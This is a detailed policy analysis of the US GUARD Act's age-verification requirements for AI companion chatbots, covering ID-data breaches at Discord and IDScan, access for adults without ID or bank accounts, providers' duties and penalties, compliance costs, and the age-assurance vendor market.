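The best-known leak of age-check data came from Discord in autumn 2025. Discord's *Notice of Data Incident* (2025) states that between 20 and 22 September an intruder entered its customer-service platform through a contractor's compromised device. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reports that about 70,000 users may have had photographs of their government IDs exposed. The intruder, who wanted a ransom, may also have obtained names, birth dates, contact details, the last four digits of payment cards and messages to support staff, but not passwords or full card numbers.

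Proton reports that the hackers claimed to have 2.1 million ID photographs and data on 5.5 million users. Discord rejected the larger numbers. 5CA, the contractor that Discord blamed, denied that it had handled IDs for Discord or that anyone had hacked its systems.

The photographs came from users appealing their age estimates. k-ID's software estimated users' ages from their faces, and people who disagreed with the result could send an ID for manual review. EFF reports that these uploads went through Discord's general ticketing system. For ordinary ID checks, Discord used a specialist vendor, Veratad, and said the data was deleted after verification, according to Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach*. Biometric Update's *Discord partner's manual age verification data breach includes selfies* calls the case clear over-retention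 and says that no age-assurance law anywhere required companies to store ID documents or face photographs.

Age-estimation software always fails some adults, so if providers offered appeals under the GUARD Act, some of these adults would send in documents to prove their age. The Act's data rules would cover those documents. Once staff had decided an appeal, the company could keep the submitted photograph only if it needed it to maintain compliance.

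A much larger leak in 2026 came from ID checks made in person. IDScan.net, a Louisiana company, supplies ID-checking technology to businesses such as car rental firms and cannabis shops. Its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) states that an intruder had access to part of its cloud storage from 4 April to 2 September. Whittaker (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* that, by the company's preliminary estimate, the breach affected 13 to 15 million people. Smalley (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* that a dark-web market was offering 153 million licence scans, about ten times the company's estimate, along with more than three million travel documents and at least 579,000 medical cards. IDScan has not explained its estimate or seen the complete set of stolen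 data, so its figure may be too low.

IDScan had the scans because keeping them was the default. Krebs found that new customers' accounts retained every record, and that businesses on the cheapest plan could not change this without paying more for scheduled deletion. Krebs also cites a September 2026 review of 26 vendors whose products capture or check IDs in person. Ten of those vendors published nothing about how long they keep the images. A vendor that kept every scan by default in companion age checks would have trouble defending the practice under the reported text.

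The stolen scans could also make age checks less reliable. The sellers' free sample was a scan of Krebs's licence, including infrared and ultraviolet images that show hidden security features. Experts told Krebs that forgers could use such images to make licences that pass automated checks.

Deleting identity data protects users better than relying on a specialist vendor does. The age-check industry can fairly point out that the Discord leak came from a support platform and the IDScan leak from scanners in shops. A reader's comment under Biometric Update's first article on Discord argued that well-designed age-check companies do not store personal data, and suggested that they should handle appeals too. But specialist companies have also had breaches. Techdirt's *Yet Another ID Verification Service Breached, Exposing Private Info* (2024) reported one at an identity-verification service that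 worked for Uber and TikTok.

On 23 November 2026, GUARD Act sponsors Katie Britt and Marsha Blackburn joined four other members of Congress in writing to IDScan, Persona and three other identity companies. In the letter, as quoted by Krebs, they urge "limited retention, collection, and sharing" of personal information where possible. The GUARD Act, however, does not require companies to delete ID images after a check.

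People can also obtain records through lawful demands. The ban on transfers has no exception for subpoenas or warrants, but courts are usually reluctant to read a general confidentiality rule as blocking either. In a comparable case that didn't involve age checks, a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2025) warned Arizona's governor that immigration enforcement and other federal agencies had "self-service access" to the personal data of all the state's residents. Immediate deletion is the industry's best answer to both demands and leaks, because a company can't hand over a licence image it no longer has.

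### Intimate conversations and anonymity

The reported text would concentrate age checks on products in which people confide, because its definition of a companion includes "emotional disclosures". A leak that connected licences to chat histories could expose named people's illnesses, affairs or thoughts of suicide. Even without the chats, a vendor's log showing that a named man had verified his age for a virtual-girlfriend app could be used to blackmail him. A double-blind check would prevent that log from being created, which is the best reason for Congress to require one.

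Many companion users already reveal who they are when they sign up with an email address, pay by card and mention their employers, relatives and home towns. A well-designed age check may therefore give the provider little new information, but a badly designed one attaches a verified legal name to an account that previously had only a pseudonym. The bill's account requirement would also let providers learn more about anyone who now uses a companion without signing in, however private the age check was.

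EFF argues that people who rely on aliases, such as abuse survivors and political dissidents, will speak differently or leave if they have to verify their age, regardless of any constitutional right to anonymity. In its view, technically separating IDs from accounts is not enough if users don't trust the separation.

After Discord announced wider age checks in early 2026, it saw a measurable loss of users, according to CyberInsider, and postponed the rollout. Its co-founder Stanislav Vishnevskiy said many people wrongly believed everyone would need a face scan or an ID. Discord had expected to classify most adults automatically from account data. Some users may therefore have left over a check they would never have faced, and press reports that describe the GUARD Act as "ID or a face scan for every user" could have the same effect.

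It is harder to say how many people would give up a companion rather than verify their age. Someone attached to a particular character may put up with a check that would drive a casual Discord user away, and many British adults accepted age checks to see pornography. People may plausibly confide less after showing an ID, but Discord's losses are not evidence for this, because they don't measure what the remaining users stopped saying.

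### Adults without ID or a bank account

Some adults who are willing to prove their age would have trouble doing so. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that 6% of American adults, or roughly 16 million people, had no bank account in 2025. The rate was 21% for those with family incomes below $25,000, 13% for Black adults and 12% for Hispanic adults, compared with 3% for white adults. A Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation survey, summarised by the bankers' association ICBA (2024), found a rate of 4.2% in 2023, but it counted households instead of individuals.

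The number of people without current government ID is less certain. EFF says that "millions of Americans" lack it but gives no count. The bill's wording may help some of them, because it requires an ID that can show the person is an adult but does not require the ID to be current. An expired licence shows the same birth date as a current one. The ID also does not have to come from an American government, so a foreign passport should qualify. But a vendor's software may reject an expired licence, and an undocumented immigrant may be afraid to upload a passport.

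An adult with an ID but no bank account can use any method except the bank one. An adult with a bank account but no usable ID can ask the bank to confirm her age, if the provider accepts this. An adult with neither usually cannot rely on her phone or app-store account, because the age it supplies must also come from an ID. She would need another form of identification backed by authentic documents, or a method in the bill's open category, such as facial age estimation or inference from an email address.

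Facial age estimation should work well for a 50-year-old with no identity documents, but a 19-year-old will usually need a document anyway. Young adults are also less likely to have a bank account. The Federal Reserve reports that 12% of people aged 18 to 29 have none, twice the overall rate. Email-based age inference may also fail for young adults who lack a financial history.

These methods help only if the provider offers them, and a provider could accept only government ID. An adult who cannot complete the available check cannot unfreeze her existing account or open a new one, even if nothing suggests that she is a minor.

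EFF criticised the introduced text for having no appeal process for errors in age estimation, and the reported text has none either. It also does not require the provider to offer a second method, decide within a fixed time or let the user retrieve old conversations. A provider risks penalties if its checks are too weak but not if it turns adults away, so its main reason to offer an alternative would be to keep a customer.

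Providers would have to re-verify accounts, so a woman who lost her licence after signing up could be locked out at the next check. She would lose access to AI companions under the reported text, including ChatGPT if it counts as one, and to every AI chatbot outside the narrow-purpose exception under the House bill.

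## What providers would have to do and what they could be fined for

A provider would first have to decide for itself whether its product is an AI companion, because the U.S. Senate's reported text provides no way to get an official answer in advance. A provider that wrongly decided its assistant was not a companion would have failed to verify any of its users. An honest mistake would be no defence to a civil claim, although it might reduce the penalty.

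### The duties in order

The table follows a provider from the first account to later checks and shows what the committee changed.

| Duty | Introduced text | Reported text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require accounts | For every AI chatbot | For AI companions |
| Freeze existing accounts on the effective date | Until the user supplies age data that the provider can verify | Until the provider verifies that the user is an adult |
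| Check new users at sign-up | Ask for age data, then verify the user's age | Verify that the user is an adult |
| Bar minors | From AI companions | From AI companions |
| Check again later | "Periodically review" verified accounts | "Periodically re-verify" them |
| Answer for vendors' mistakes | Yes | Yes, and hire no vendor tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |

Both texts would take effect 180 days after enactment. The freeze has no exception for people who have already proved their age, so a provider would have to freeze their accounts too. It could probably restore them at once, since the reported text does not require the check to come after the freeze. A sensible provider would therefore spend the 180 days checking as many users as it could, so that they would not all need a check on the same day.

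Neither text defines "periodically". A provider could easily defend a yearly check, but not a single repeat after ten years. The committee's change from "review" to "re-verify" makes it harder for a provider to argue that searching its records for suspicious accounts is enough.

If a vendor's software wrongly identifies a 14-year-old as an adult, the provider is still responsible. The provider could sign a contract that makes the vendor cover its losses, but the government would not have to pursue the vendor first.

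### Disclosures for every chatbot

Search assistants, coding tools and other general chatbots would be exempt from the age checks if they are not companions, but they would still have to make disclosures. At the start of each conversation, a chatbot would have to tell the user that it is an AI system and not a human. It would also have to warn users, and remind them at "reasonably regular intervals", that it offers no professional services in medicine, psychology, law or finance, and that they should go to someone licensed in the field for those. The bill as introduced would also have required chatbots to repeat the AI disclosure every 30 minutes.

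A chatbot may not present itself as a licensed professional, even indirectly. The provider must also ensure that it does not claim to be human "or otherwise respond deceptively when asked". The words "when asked" may apply only to deceptive responses or also to claims to be human, so it is unclear whether a character may say "I'm only human" in a story the user requested.

The notice about professional services has no exception for chatbots that do provide such services. A clinic that offered patients a general health chatbot might have to tell them that the chatbot does not provide medical services, which would be confusing and possibly untrue.

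### Civil penalties and who can seek them

The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 for each violation of the duties above, up from $100,000 in the introduced text.

The bill does not specify what counts as one violation. It states only that each violation "shall be considered a separate violation". If a provider failed to check 1,000 users, a court might count one violation for the faulty process, with a maximum fine of $250,000, or one for each unchecked account, with a maximum of $250 million. Similarly, a court might count a missing disclosure once or once for every conversation. The fine could be lower than the maximum, because courts normally consider the harm and the company's good faith when they set the amount.

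Only the United States Attorney General could ask for civil penalties or restitution. A state attorney general could sue on behalf of the state's residents, but only for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. An injunction could still be expensive, for example if the provider had to close a companion app until it fixed the age check.

Groups on both sides have overstated the states' powers. EFF says federal and state officials would both enforce the $250,000 fines. Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, says state attorneys general could bring criminal cases. The reported text does not give states either power.

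The committee also removed a clause that would have let the Attorney General issue subpoenas to investigate violations. Government lawyers could still demand documents after filing a civil suit, but they would find it harder to learn how a provider's age check worked before deciding whether to sue. Neither version of the bill lets parents or users sue under the Act, although they could still bring claims under other laws.

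### When a minor passes the check

Suppose a companion app uses facial age estimation with a challenge age of 25. If the software estimates a 17-year-old's age as 27 and lets her in, her access alone is probably not a violation under the reported text.

Section 6 requires a provider to bar a user if its age verification process "determines that an individual is a minor". If the process mistakes a minor for an adult, that condition isn't met. The bill as introduced has the same condition in section 6. Section 5 requires a process that works with "reasonable certainty", which allows for some mistakes.

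The provider would still have to show that its process was reasonable, and the 17-year-old would be evidence against it. One such user would be weak evidence, but a few hundred in the same school district would suggest that the challenge age was too low or the vendor's software was poor.

The provider's legal position changes if the user later tells the chatbot that she is 17. Section 6 refers to what the verification process determines, so a provider might argue that it could wait until the next scheduled check. A court would probably not accept that argument from a company that had seen the message and done nothing. Suspending the account and verifying her age again would be safer.

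A safe harbour, a rule that treats a company as compliant if it takes specified steps, would remove much of this uncertainty. The GUARD Act has no safe harbour and no list of approved products. The federal children's privacy law has a safe harbour under which companies can join industry programmes approved by the Federal Trade Commission.

The bill's reported text gives identity documents, and ages derived from them, as examples of "reasonable" methods. A provider that used one properly would have a good defence. The bill does not name facial age estimation. The trade association CCIA complains on its blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, that companies cannot know which methods are "reasonable". This criticism is too strong for the methods the bill names, but much fairer for facial age estimation.

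### Federal regulations and state laws

The Attorney General could fill some of these gaps with regulations. The introduced text allowed any regulations "necessary to carry out this Act", but the reported text allows them only for sections 5 and 6. Those regulations may not impose a requirement that the Act does not expressly authorise, or regulate AI systems beyond the Act's duties and offences.

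An optional list of acceptable methods would probably be within these limits because it would not require anything, but a rule requiring every provider to use a particular method would probably exceed them. A yearly deadline for re-verification is a less clear case. The Act expressly requires periodic checks, so the Attorney General could argue that the deadline only explains "periodically", while a provider could reply that Congress deliberately left out a number.

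Even an official list would give less protection than a safe harbour written into the Act. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, so a state attorney general could ask a court to find a listed method unreasonable. A later administration could also withdraw the list.

Providers would also have to follow state laws that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the GUARD Act, which the bill preserves. The bill does not explain how to compare state and federal protections. A state might, for example, let teenagers use companion chatbots with a parent's consent but strictly limit what the chatbots may say. That law would be weaker than the GUARD Act on access but stronger on content. A provider could comply with both by barring minors and applying the content limits to adults, so a court might not need to decide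 which law protects users better.

A separate Senate draft from September would give companies more uniform rules by overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress passed both that draft and the GUARD Act without reconciling them, providers would have to work out which state chatbot laws still applied.

### The criminal offences

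The bill's two criminal offences apply to all AI chatbots, not just companion chatbots. Each carries a fine of up to $250,000 but no prison term.

The offence on sexual content covers making publicly available a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, describes or simulates such conduct to them erotically, or gives them certain erotic material. The other offence covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to kill or injure themselves, or to commit homicide or imminent violence.

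For either offence, prosecutors must prove that the provider knew what the chatbot did or acted with "reckless disregard". Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk. A company that left its chatbot unchanged after receiving repeated reports of it engaging in sexual role-play with 14-year-olds would be an obvious target for prosecution. One bizarre answer from a carefully tested chatbot should not be enough to prove recklessness.

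The introduced text was much harsher. It would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that merely "poses a risk" of soliciting minors into sexual conduct, and developers know that almost any general chatbot poses some risk. Roll Call, which covers Congress, describes the committee's version as softer for this reason. The committee's version also removed designing or developing a chatbot from the offences, leaving only making it publicly available. A company that licenses a model to other businesses would therefore be less exposed to prosecution.

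The committee also limited the offence on self-harm and violence to chatbots that target minors. Under the bill as introduced, a provider could face prosecution if its chatbot encouraged suicide, whatever the user's age. The change gives providers a reason to find out which users are minors.

### Whether general assistants would check everyone anyway

The reported text does not require providers of general assistants that aren't companions to verify users' ages. A provider might do so anyway to avoid prosecution, since it can't be guilty of serving erotic material to minors if none of its users are minors.

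An age check would make little sense as a precaution against chatbots encouraging self-harm or violence. No reputable provider wants its assistant to urge anyone, adult or child, to commit suicide, so it would try to prevent such answers for all users. Checking ages would add cost and leave adults exposed to the same dangerous behaviour.

Sexual content is different because some adults want it and some companies sell it. A provider could prohibit erotic role-play for everyone or keep it behind an age check. With the second option, only users who wanted the adult features would have to prove their age.

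A provider could also treat users as teenagers by default when it is unsure of their age. This would protect most minors from the content that the offences cover, but would also restrict some adults. It would be weaker evidence of care than an ID check. However, the criminal offences require recklessness, so a provider would not have to classify every user correctly to avoid them. The criminal provisions alone therefore seem unlikely to lead providers to check everyone. Providers have a much stronger reason to do so because the definition of a companion is uncertain and could bring general assistants directly under section 5.

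### What the checks could cost

The two examples below use assumed prices and drop-out rates, because vendors often negotiate prices by volume and the share of users who drop out depends on the product. One is a companion service with five million accounts, and the other is a developer whose companion has 20,000 users.

In both, a tenth of the users are minors. A tenth of users leave before the face estimate, and the rest get one at 10 cents each. Anyone estimated to be under 25 then needs an ID check, which costs $1.50. The software sends 9.2% of adults to the ID check, as Yoti's program would have done in the government test described earlier, and a quarter of those adults give up. Minors who fail the face estimate do not go on to the ID check.

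| | Five million accounts | 20,000 users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face estimates | 4,500,000 | 18,000 |
| Cost of face estimates | $450,000 | $1,800 |
| Adults asked for an ID | 372,600 | 1,490 |
| Adults who complete the ID check | 279,450 | 1,118 |
| Cost of ID checks | $419,175 | $1,677 |
| Total paid to vendors | $869,175 | $3,477 |
| Adults lost | 543,150 | 2,173 |

Both services would pay about 17 cents per account. If each adult brought in $10 a year, the larger service would lose $5.4 million in annual revenue from people who left, about six times what it would pay its vendors. The smaller one would lose about $21,700. Under these assumptions, a provider should care more about making the check quick than making it cheap.

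An app popular with young adults would pay its vendor more because more of its users would need an ID check. Minors who fail the face estimate might also try an ID. If all of them did so at the larger service, and the vendor charged for failed attempts, the bill would rise by about $650,000.

Checking everyone's ID would cost much more. At the same prices, and if a quarter of users gave up, the larger service would pay about $5.1 million to verify its adults and would lose 1,125,000 of them. The committee may have saved a large companion service several million dollars by dropping the rule that every user must complete every check.

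Re-verification would add to these totals. Repeating the whole process after a year would cost the larger service about another $816,000 if no more users left. But some users would leave at each round, and people who had already completed an ID check could reasonably ask why they had to do it again.

Small developers would have more trouble with fixed costs. If legal advice and software changes cost each service $25,000, the larger one would pay half a cent per account and the smaller one $1.25 per user, about seven times what it pays its vendors. A single maximum penalty would cost the larger service 5 cents per account. For the smaller developer, it would exceed the $180,000 that its adult users had brought in each year.

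R Street's *Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill* quotes a similar argument against the CHAT Act, that "large companies can absorb compliance costs; small companies often cannot". EFF predicts that some small developers would remove conversational features or avoid making certain tools. In the example, a developer unsure whether its product counted as a companion might sensibly remove the character's name and affectionate replies instead of paying a lawyer to defend them.

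### What companies already do

Character.AI went furthest in restricting minors before any federal law required it. On 29 October 2025, the day after Hawley introduced the bill, the company said it would end "open-ended" chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that it would limit minors to two hours a day at first, lower that limit over the following weeks, and introduce a new age-assurance system. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists the restriction as in force from 25 November.

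Those remaining features might fall outside the GUARD Act. The bill defines an AI chatbot as accepting open-ended input, so a story in which the user only picks from a menu would not qualify, though one that let the user type anything to a character probably would.

Tech Oversight cites Character.AI's restrictions as evidence that companies can do what the bill would require. The restrictions show that a large companion service can stop offering chats to minors, but they are weaker evidence that it can do so and prosper. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, reported the company's bankruptcy in October. The restrictions may not have caused the bankruptcy, since the company was also facing several lawsuits over harm to children.

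OpenAI instead keeps minors on ChatGPT but changes the product for them. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published in August 2026, says that the company automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Users don't have to verify their age to keep using the teen version, except where the law requires it, as in Italy. Adults can verify their age to leave it, and OpenAI says that Persona deletes their ID or selfie within seven days of the check.

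The teen version of ChatGPT would help OpenAI argue that it does not offer minors an AI companion. According to The Next Web, the chatbot should not call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings or is sentient. These rules address affection and sentient beings, which are parts of the bill's definition of an AI companion. But teenagers could still confide in the chatbot, which could be enough on its own to make it a companion. If ChatGPT were a companion, OpenAI would have to bar minors from the teen version too and verify the ages of the adults it now admits based on a predicted age.

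Meta may find the age checks easier to add because its August settlement with the states already requires it to assess users' ages (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*). It could reuse some of the results for its AI characters. In January 2026, Meta announced that it was suspending teenagers' access to those characters until a new version was ready.

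At the end of 2025, other companies had very different age rules. Anthropic limited Claude to adults and closed accounts it found belonged to minors. Google offered Gemini to teenagers and, under parental supervision, to younger children. xAI's terms let 13- to 17-year-olds use Grok with a parent's permission. These policies may have changed since. An adults-only rule would not satisfy the GUARD Act unless the company verified users' ages, and a parent's permission would not let a minor use an AI companion.

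### The industry's objections and the sponsors' replies

In a letter to the committee a week before the vote, the trade association NetChoice (2026) argued that repeated checks would give thieves repeated chances to steal identity data, and that restaurants and airlines with chat features would have to check the age of every visitor to their websites. The committee dealt with most of the objection about websites by limiting the checks to AI companions. It did nothing about the risk of identity theft, and the new wording on re-verification arguably strengthens that objection.

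Other parts of the letter were wrong even about the introduced text. NetChoice called the bill a "wholesale ban" on AI for under-18s, but the bill barred them only from AI companions. NetChoice also wrote that government officials would sift through users' data, but no clause sends the data to the government. R Street's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* wrongly claims that the introduced text specifically prohibited age estimation. That text allowed other methods if they were reliable and accurate.

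CCIA argues on its blog that companies would limit their products instead of investing in better safety measures. This is plausible for features such as memory and named characters, although the bill's supporters might reply that they want some of these limits. The argument is more persuasive when a company makes a helpful assistant less responsive to a distressed adult, because the bill is meant to protect minors.

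Several critics would rather give parents more control. Ambrose, of the think tank ITIF, proposes that Congress require operating systems to offer a "child flag". A parent would switch it on when setting up a phone, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child. Adults would not have to prove their age, and chatbot providers would collect no new data. But the system would treat everyone as an adult by default, so it would not protect a child whose parents never set the flag or who used another device.

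Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill with a similar emphasis in the week of the committee vote. Roll Call reports that his bill would require family accounts for children under 13 and make them optional for teenagers. Parents could limit their children's time with a chatbot and read logs of the conversations. Providers would apply the rules to users they knew were minors and would not have to verify everyone's age. This would be much cheaper for providers, but it would give them a reason to avoid learning which users are minors.

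Cruz voted for the GUARD Act, then called for changes to its restrictions on minors. He cited a Texas school that he said had achieved extraordinary results using AI, according to Medill News Service (2026). The companion ban mostly doesn't cover schoolwork tools, so his example is a better argument for defining companions more clearly than for letting minors use them. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, also voted for the bill but wanted to "fine-tune" the age checks because of privacy and security risks.

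The sponsors have mostly answered the industry by questioning its motives. In remarks published by his office, Senator Blumenthal said he was "done with 'trust us'" after watching social media companies regulate themselves. He predicted that "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" would invoke free speech and free enterprise against the bill. Medill News Service reports that Hawley told the committee no amount of profit could justify the harm to families.

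Reporting on state laws gives some support to Blumenthal's prediction about lobbying. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to word safety rules so that some of their main products are exempt. But whatever the companies' motives, providers may still be unable to tell in advance which age checks are good enough. To combine strict enforcement with fair warning, senators could add a safe harbour for providers whose checks meet a published error limit and keep the $250,000 penalty for the rest.

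## What the bill would mean for age-assurance and biometrics companies

The reported text would bring new customers to age-assurance companies, but how many depends on the definition of an AI companion, which isn't settled. Vendors might earn about $2 million from the first round of checks if only people who use chatbots for companionship needed one, and could earn twelve times as much if general assistants such as ChatGPT counted as companions.

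### What the companies sell

Dozens of vendors now offer age checks. Many began by verifying customers' identities for banks, according to Bloomberg Government, and expanded as age laws spread.

| Function | Main companies | What a chatbot provider would get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking identity documents | Jumio, Veratad | Proof of age from a licence or passport |
| Estimating age from faces | Yoti, Paravision, Incode | A quick first check for most users |
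| Detecting fake faces | iProov, FaceTec | Assurance that a live person is on camera |
| Combining several methods | Persona, Socure, k-ID | One service that sends each user to a suitable check |
| Reusable credentials | OpenAge, AgeAware | Proof that a user passed a check elsewhere |
| Operating systems and app stores | Apple, Google | An age attached to the user's phone account |

The categories overlap. Incode also verifies identities, and Persona uses Paravision's face-analysis software in its own service.

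Persona has the strongest position among AI providers because it already checks ages for ChatGPT. Yoti's clients include TikTok, Sony, Pinterest and Meta, which has its own AI characters, according to The Star's *Selfie-based age checks boom as govts push for online controls* (2025). Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, gave companies facing unclear laws the sensible advice to "optimize for flexibility" so that they can treat each region differently, which is a service Persona sells.

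In the trade press, Biometric Update's *Age assurance a baseline requirement for AI in new White House framework* discusses a White House policy paper that asks Congress to require age assurance for AI services. It ranks Yoti as perhaps the best placed to serve large AI platforms, with liveness specialists and firms such as Persona handling harder cases. It says companies that rely on document uploads will probably lose out to faster methods, because uploads are too slow for mass use.

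This ranking applies only partly to the GUARD Act. The White House paper would accept a parent's statement of a child's age, which favours light checks. The bill's reported text requires proof that the user is an adult and lists identity documents first, so companies that check documents would keep a large share of the work.

### How many people would need a check

The table starts with about 267 million adults, the number implied by the Federal Reserve's bank account figures, and applies the survey shares that the Congressional Research Service cites. It uses the prices and drop-out rates assumed earlier, counts one account per adult, and excludes minors.

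| Who needs a check | Share of adults | Adults | Vendors' revenue from the first round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All chatbot users (introduced text or House bill) | 50% | 133 million | $150 million |
| All chatbot users (reported text, if general assistants are companions for everyone) | Up to 50% | Up to 133 million | Up to $24 million |
| People who seek emotional support (reported text, applied user by user) | 10% | 27 million | $4.9 million |
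| People who seek companionship (reported text, dedicated companions only) | 4% | 11 million | $2 million |

The first row assumes that providers ask everyone for an ID, because the introduced text would have required them to put every user through every check. The other rows assume that providers estimate each user's age from their face, then ask adults who look younger than 25 for an ID.

Changing "chatbot" to "companion" cuts the number of people whose ages must be checked by 92% on the narrowest reading and 80% on the next. On the broadest reading, it may exclude hardly anyone, but vendors' revenue would still fall by about 84% because the committee also let providers use a cheap check first and an expensive one only when needed. That change could matter more to vendors than the narrower scope.

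Document checks would bring in about half the revenue in the last three rows, although only about 6% of adults would complete one. A vendor that sold only face estimates would miss that revenue.

The estimates could be too low or too high. Someone with accounts at two companion services would need two checks, which would double the vendors' revenue from that person. Checks on minors who tried to get access would add more. But providers might use account records to clear many existing users without buying a check. McConvey (2026), in *Discord launches age-adaptive design, says 90% of users won’t need active checks*, reports that Discord expects to do this for nine in ten users and send the rest to k-ID. At that rate, the $24 million in the second row would fall to $2.4 million. A companion provider could not do the same for new users, who have no account history, and would take a legal risk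 by doing it for existing ones.

Providers would have to freeze all existing companion accounts on the same day, so vendors would receive most of the first round of checks within a few weeks. Demand would then drop to new users and repeat checks. Yoti runs about a million checks a day for all its clients. If a tenth of the 27 million people in the third row gave up before starting, Yoti would need more than three weeks at its current pace to run face estimates for the remaining 24 million. Large vendors with spare capacity would have an advantage over small ones.

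### Vendors' forecasts

None of these totals would transform the industry. Yoti had revenue of £20 million, about $26 million, in the year to March 2025, and forecast 50% growth for the following year. Even on the broadest reading of the reported text, the first round would bring the whole industry slightly less than Yoti's 2024–25 revenue.

The industry's own forecasts are much larger. In 2021 the Age Verification Providers Association predicted revenue of almost $10 billion a year across the 37 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Space Daily. The highest estimate in the table is 1.5% of that. The two figures are compatible because the forecast covers every kind of age check in many countries. But the association's members would earn that revenue, and they benefit when investors and legislators believe the forecast.

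Trade news also calls for caution. Biometric Update's *Biometric age assurance market gears up for rapid expansion as rules clarify* describes a market "taking off" and mentions a $163 million contract that Socure won with a partner. That contract is worth more than the entire first round under the introduced text. But Socure also verifies identities for governments, so its success is weak evidence of demand for age checks on chatbots.

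Some vendors may also be planning for the wrong bill. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* reports the committee's 30 April 2026 vote, then describes both the House and Senate versions as requiring an age check from every chatbot user. A vendor that relied on the article could overestimate the number of customers twelvefold.

### Repeat checks and age keys

Providers would have to "periodically re-verify" their users, which could bring vendors repeat sales. If a provider put everyone through the whole process again each year, its vendor would earn nearly as much in the second year as in the first. But providers would have good reason to avoid this, since every round costs money and drives some adults away. A reusable age credential would be a cheaper way to repeat a check.

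AgeKeys, from the OpenAge Initiative that k-ID launched in November 2025, could serve this purpose. Biometric Update's *With OpenAge, k-ID presents itself as one big interoperable solution for age* explains that the user first passes a facial age estimate or a document check. The user's device then creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one. It uses that key to show other services that it holds the credential. k-ID built the system on published passkey standards that all major platforms support.

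Age keys fit the re-verification duty well because unlocking one with a fingerprint or face helps show that the account has not passed to someone else. According to k-ID, the credential can also expire or require a new check after a period that depends on the risk. This flexibility is useful because the bill sets no interval between checks.

Reuse can also spread a mistake. If a facial estimate passes a 17-year-old as an adult and she receives an age key, she can enter every companion service that accepts the key, with no second scan. k-ID says that participants can report and revoke fraudulent keys, but someone must first notice the problem. A cautious provider might accept only keys issued after an ID check.

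The scheme has attracted large companies. Biometric Update's *Meta, Socure join OpenAge’s reusable age check initiative* reports that Meta committed to offering AgeKeys on its platforms in 2026, and that the system had already processed more than seven million checks, about as many as Yoti processes in a week. Snap, Discord and the toy maker Hasbro already used k-ID. Persona, Incode and Veratad joined soon afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Persona, Incode, Veratad join k-ID’s OpenAge initiative for reusable age checks*.

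Vendors support a scheme that would reduce the number of checks they sell, probably because they expect reusable credentials to arrive anyway and want to sell the first check, on which the later ones depend. A vendor outside the network could lose both the first check and the later ones.

The nonprofit euCONSENT has launched AgeAware, which Biometric Update describes as a rival to AgeKeys. Corby, who leads the trade association, promotes AgeAware and says it requires audits and certification. A chatbot provider might have to accept credentials from both systems, and could pay a company such as Persona to handle the differences between them.

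### Vendors tied to four countries

The reported text would stop providers from hiring some foreign vendors for age checks. It excludes any company that is "closely affiliated with" a "covered nation", has its principal place of business there, or is incorporated or organised under that country's laws. The introduced text and the House bill have no such rule.

The GUARD Act borrows the term "covered nation" from a defence-procurement law about magnets, tungsten and similar materials. The U.S. Code (2022) lists four countries: North Korea, China, Russia and Iran. An unofficial copy last checked on 17 December 2025 has the same list. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a defence act signed the next day changed the restrictions in that section, partly by adding materials, but there is no sign that it changed the list of countries.

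The rule would do little harm to the main vendors. Yoti is British, k-ID is based in Singapore, and Persona, Paravision and Incode are American. It would mostly keep out future competitors, including Chinese developers of face-analysis software that might otherwise win business by charging less.

The rule's reach depends on the phrase "closely affiliated", which the bill does not define. A vendor controlled by a Chinese company would certainly count, but one with a small Chinese investor might not. An American vendor that licensed its age-estimation software from a Chinese developer is even harder to classify, because the rule covers the company that the provider hires, and a software licence alone may not make that vendor closely affiliated with the developer. A careful provider would ask its vendor who wrote the software and where it sends the images.

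The rule also applies only to third parties, so a companion service run from Shanghai could check its American users' ages itself if it met the bill's other requirements. This is a large gap if the purpose is to keep Americans' licence photographs out of these four countries.

### Standards and certification

The reported text names no technical standard, approved auditor or certificate. Vendors would therefore have to persuade providers, and perhaps later a court, that their products are reasonable.

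Several age-assurance standards already exist. ISO/IEC 27566-1, the first part of an international standard, covers how a system works, its privacy, security and performance, and whether users will accept it, according to Biometric Update's *Private sector age verification providers aren’t dying*. McConvey (2026) reports in *Part 3 of international age assurance systems, covering analysis, now in public* that a third part, which gives guidance on comparing systems that use different methods, reached public draft in September. IEEE, an engineers' association, has its own standard for online age verification, IEEE 2089.1.

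A standard becomes useful to buyers when an independent body tests products against it, as the Age Check Certification Scheme does in Britain. The scheme also helps certify companies under a British government framework for digital identity, which covered 55 providers, including Persona, in early 2025, according to Biometric Update. That framework applies to identity services in general, so being on its register does not show how often a company's software mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult.

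An American provider could still cite a certificate as evidence of care. It would be most persuasive if the auditor had tested the software version and challenge age that the provider used. A court would not have to accept it, because the legal question is whether the process determines adulthood with reasonable certainty. A system can follow a standard's procedures and still make too many mistakes to meet that test.

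The Federal Trade Commission's policy on children under 13 is a model for tying certification to legal protection. Bloomberg Government reports that companies must take "reasonable steps" to audit the accuracy of their age checks if they want certain protections under the policy. The GUARD Act offers no similar protection to companies that audit their age checks.

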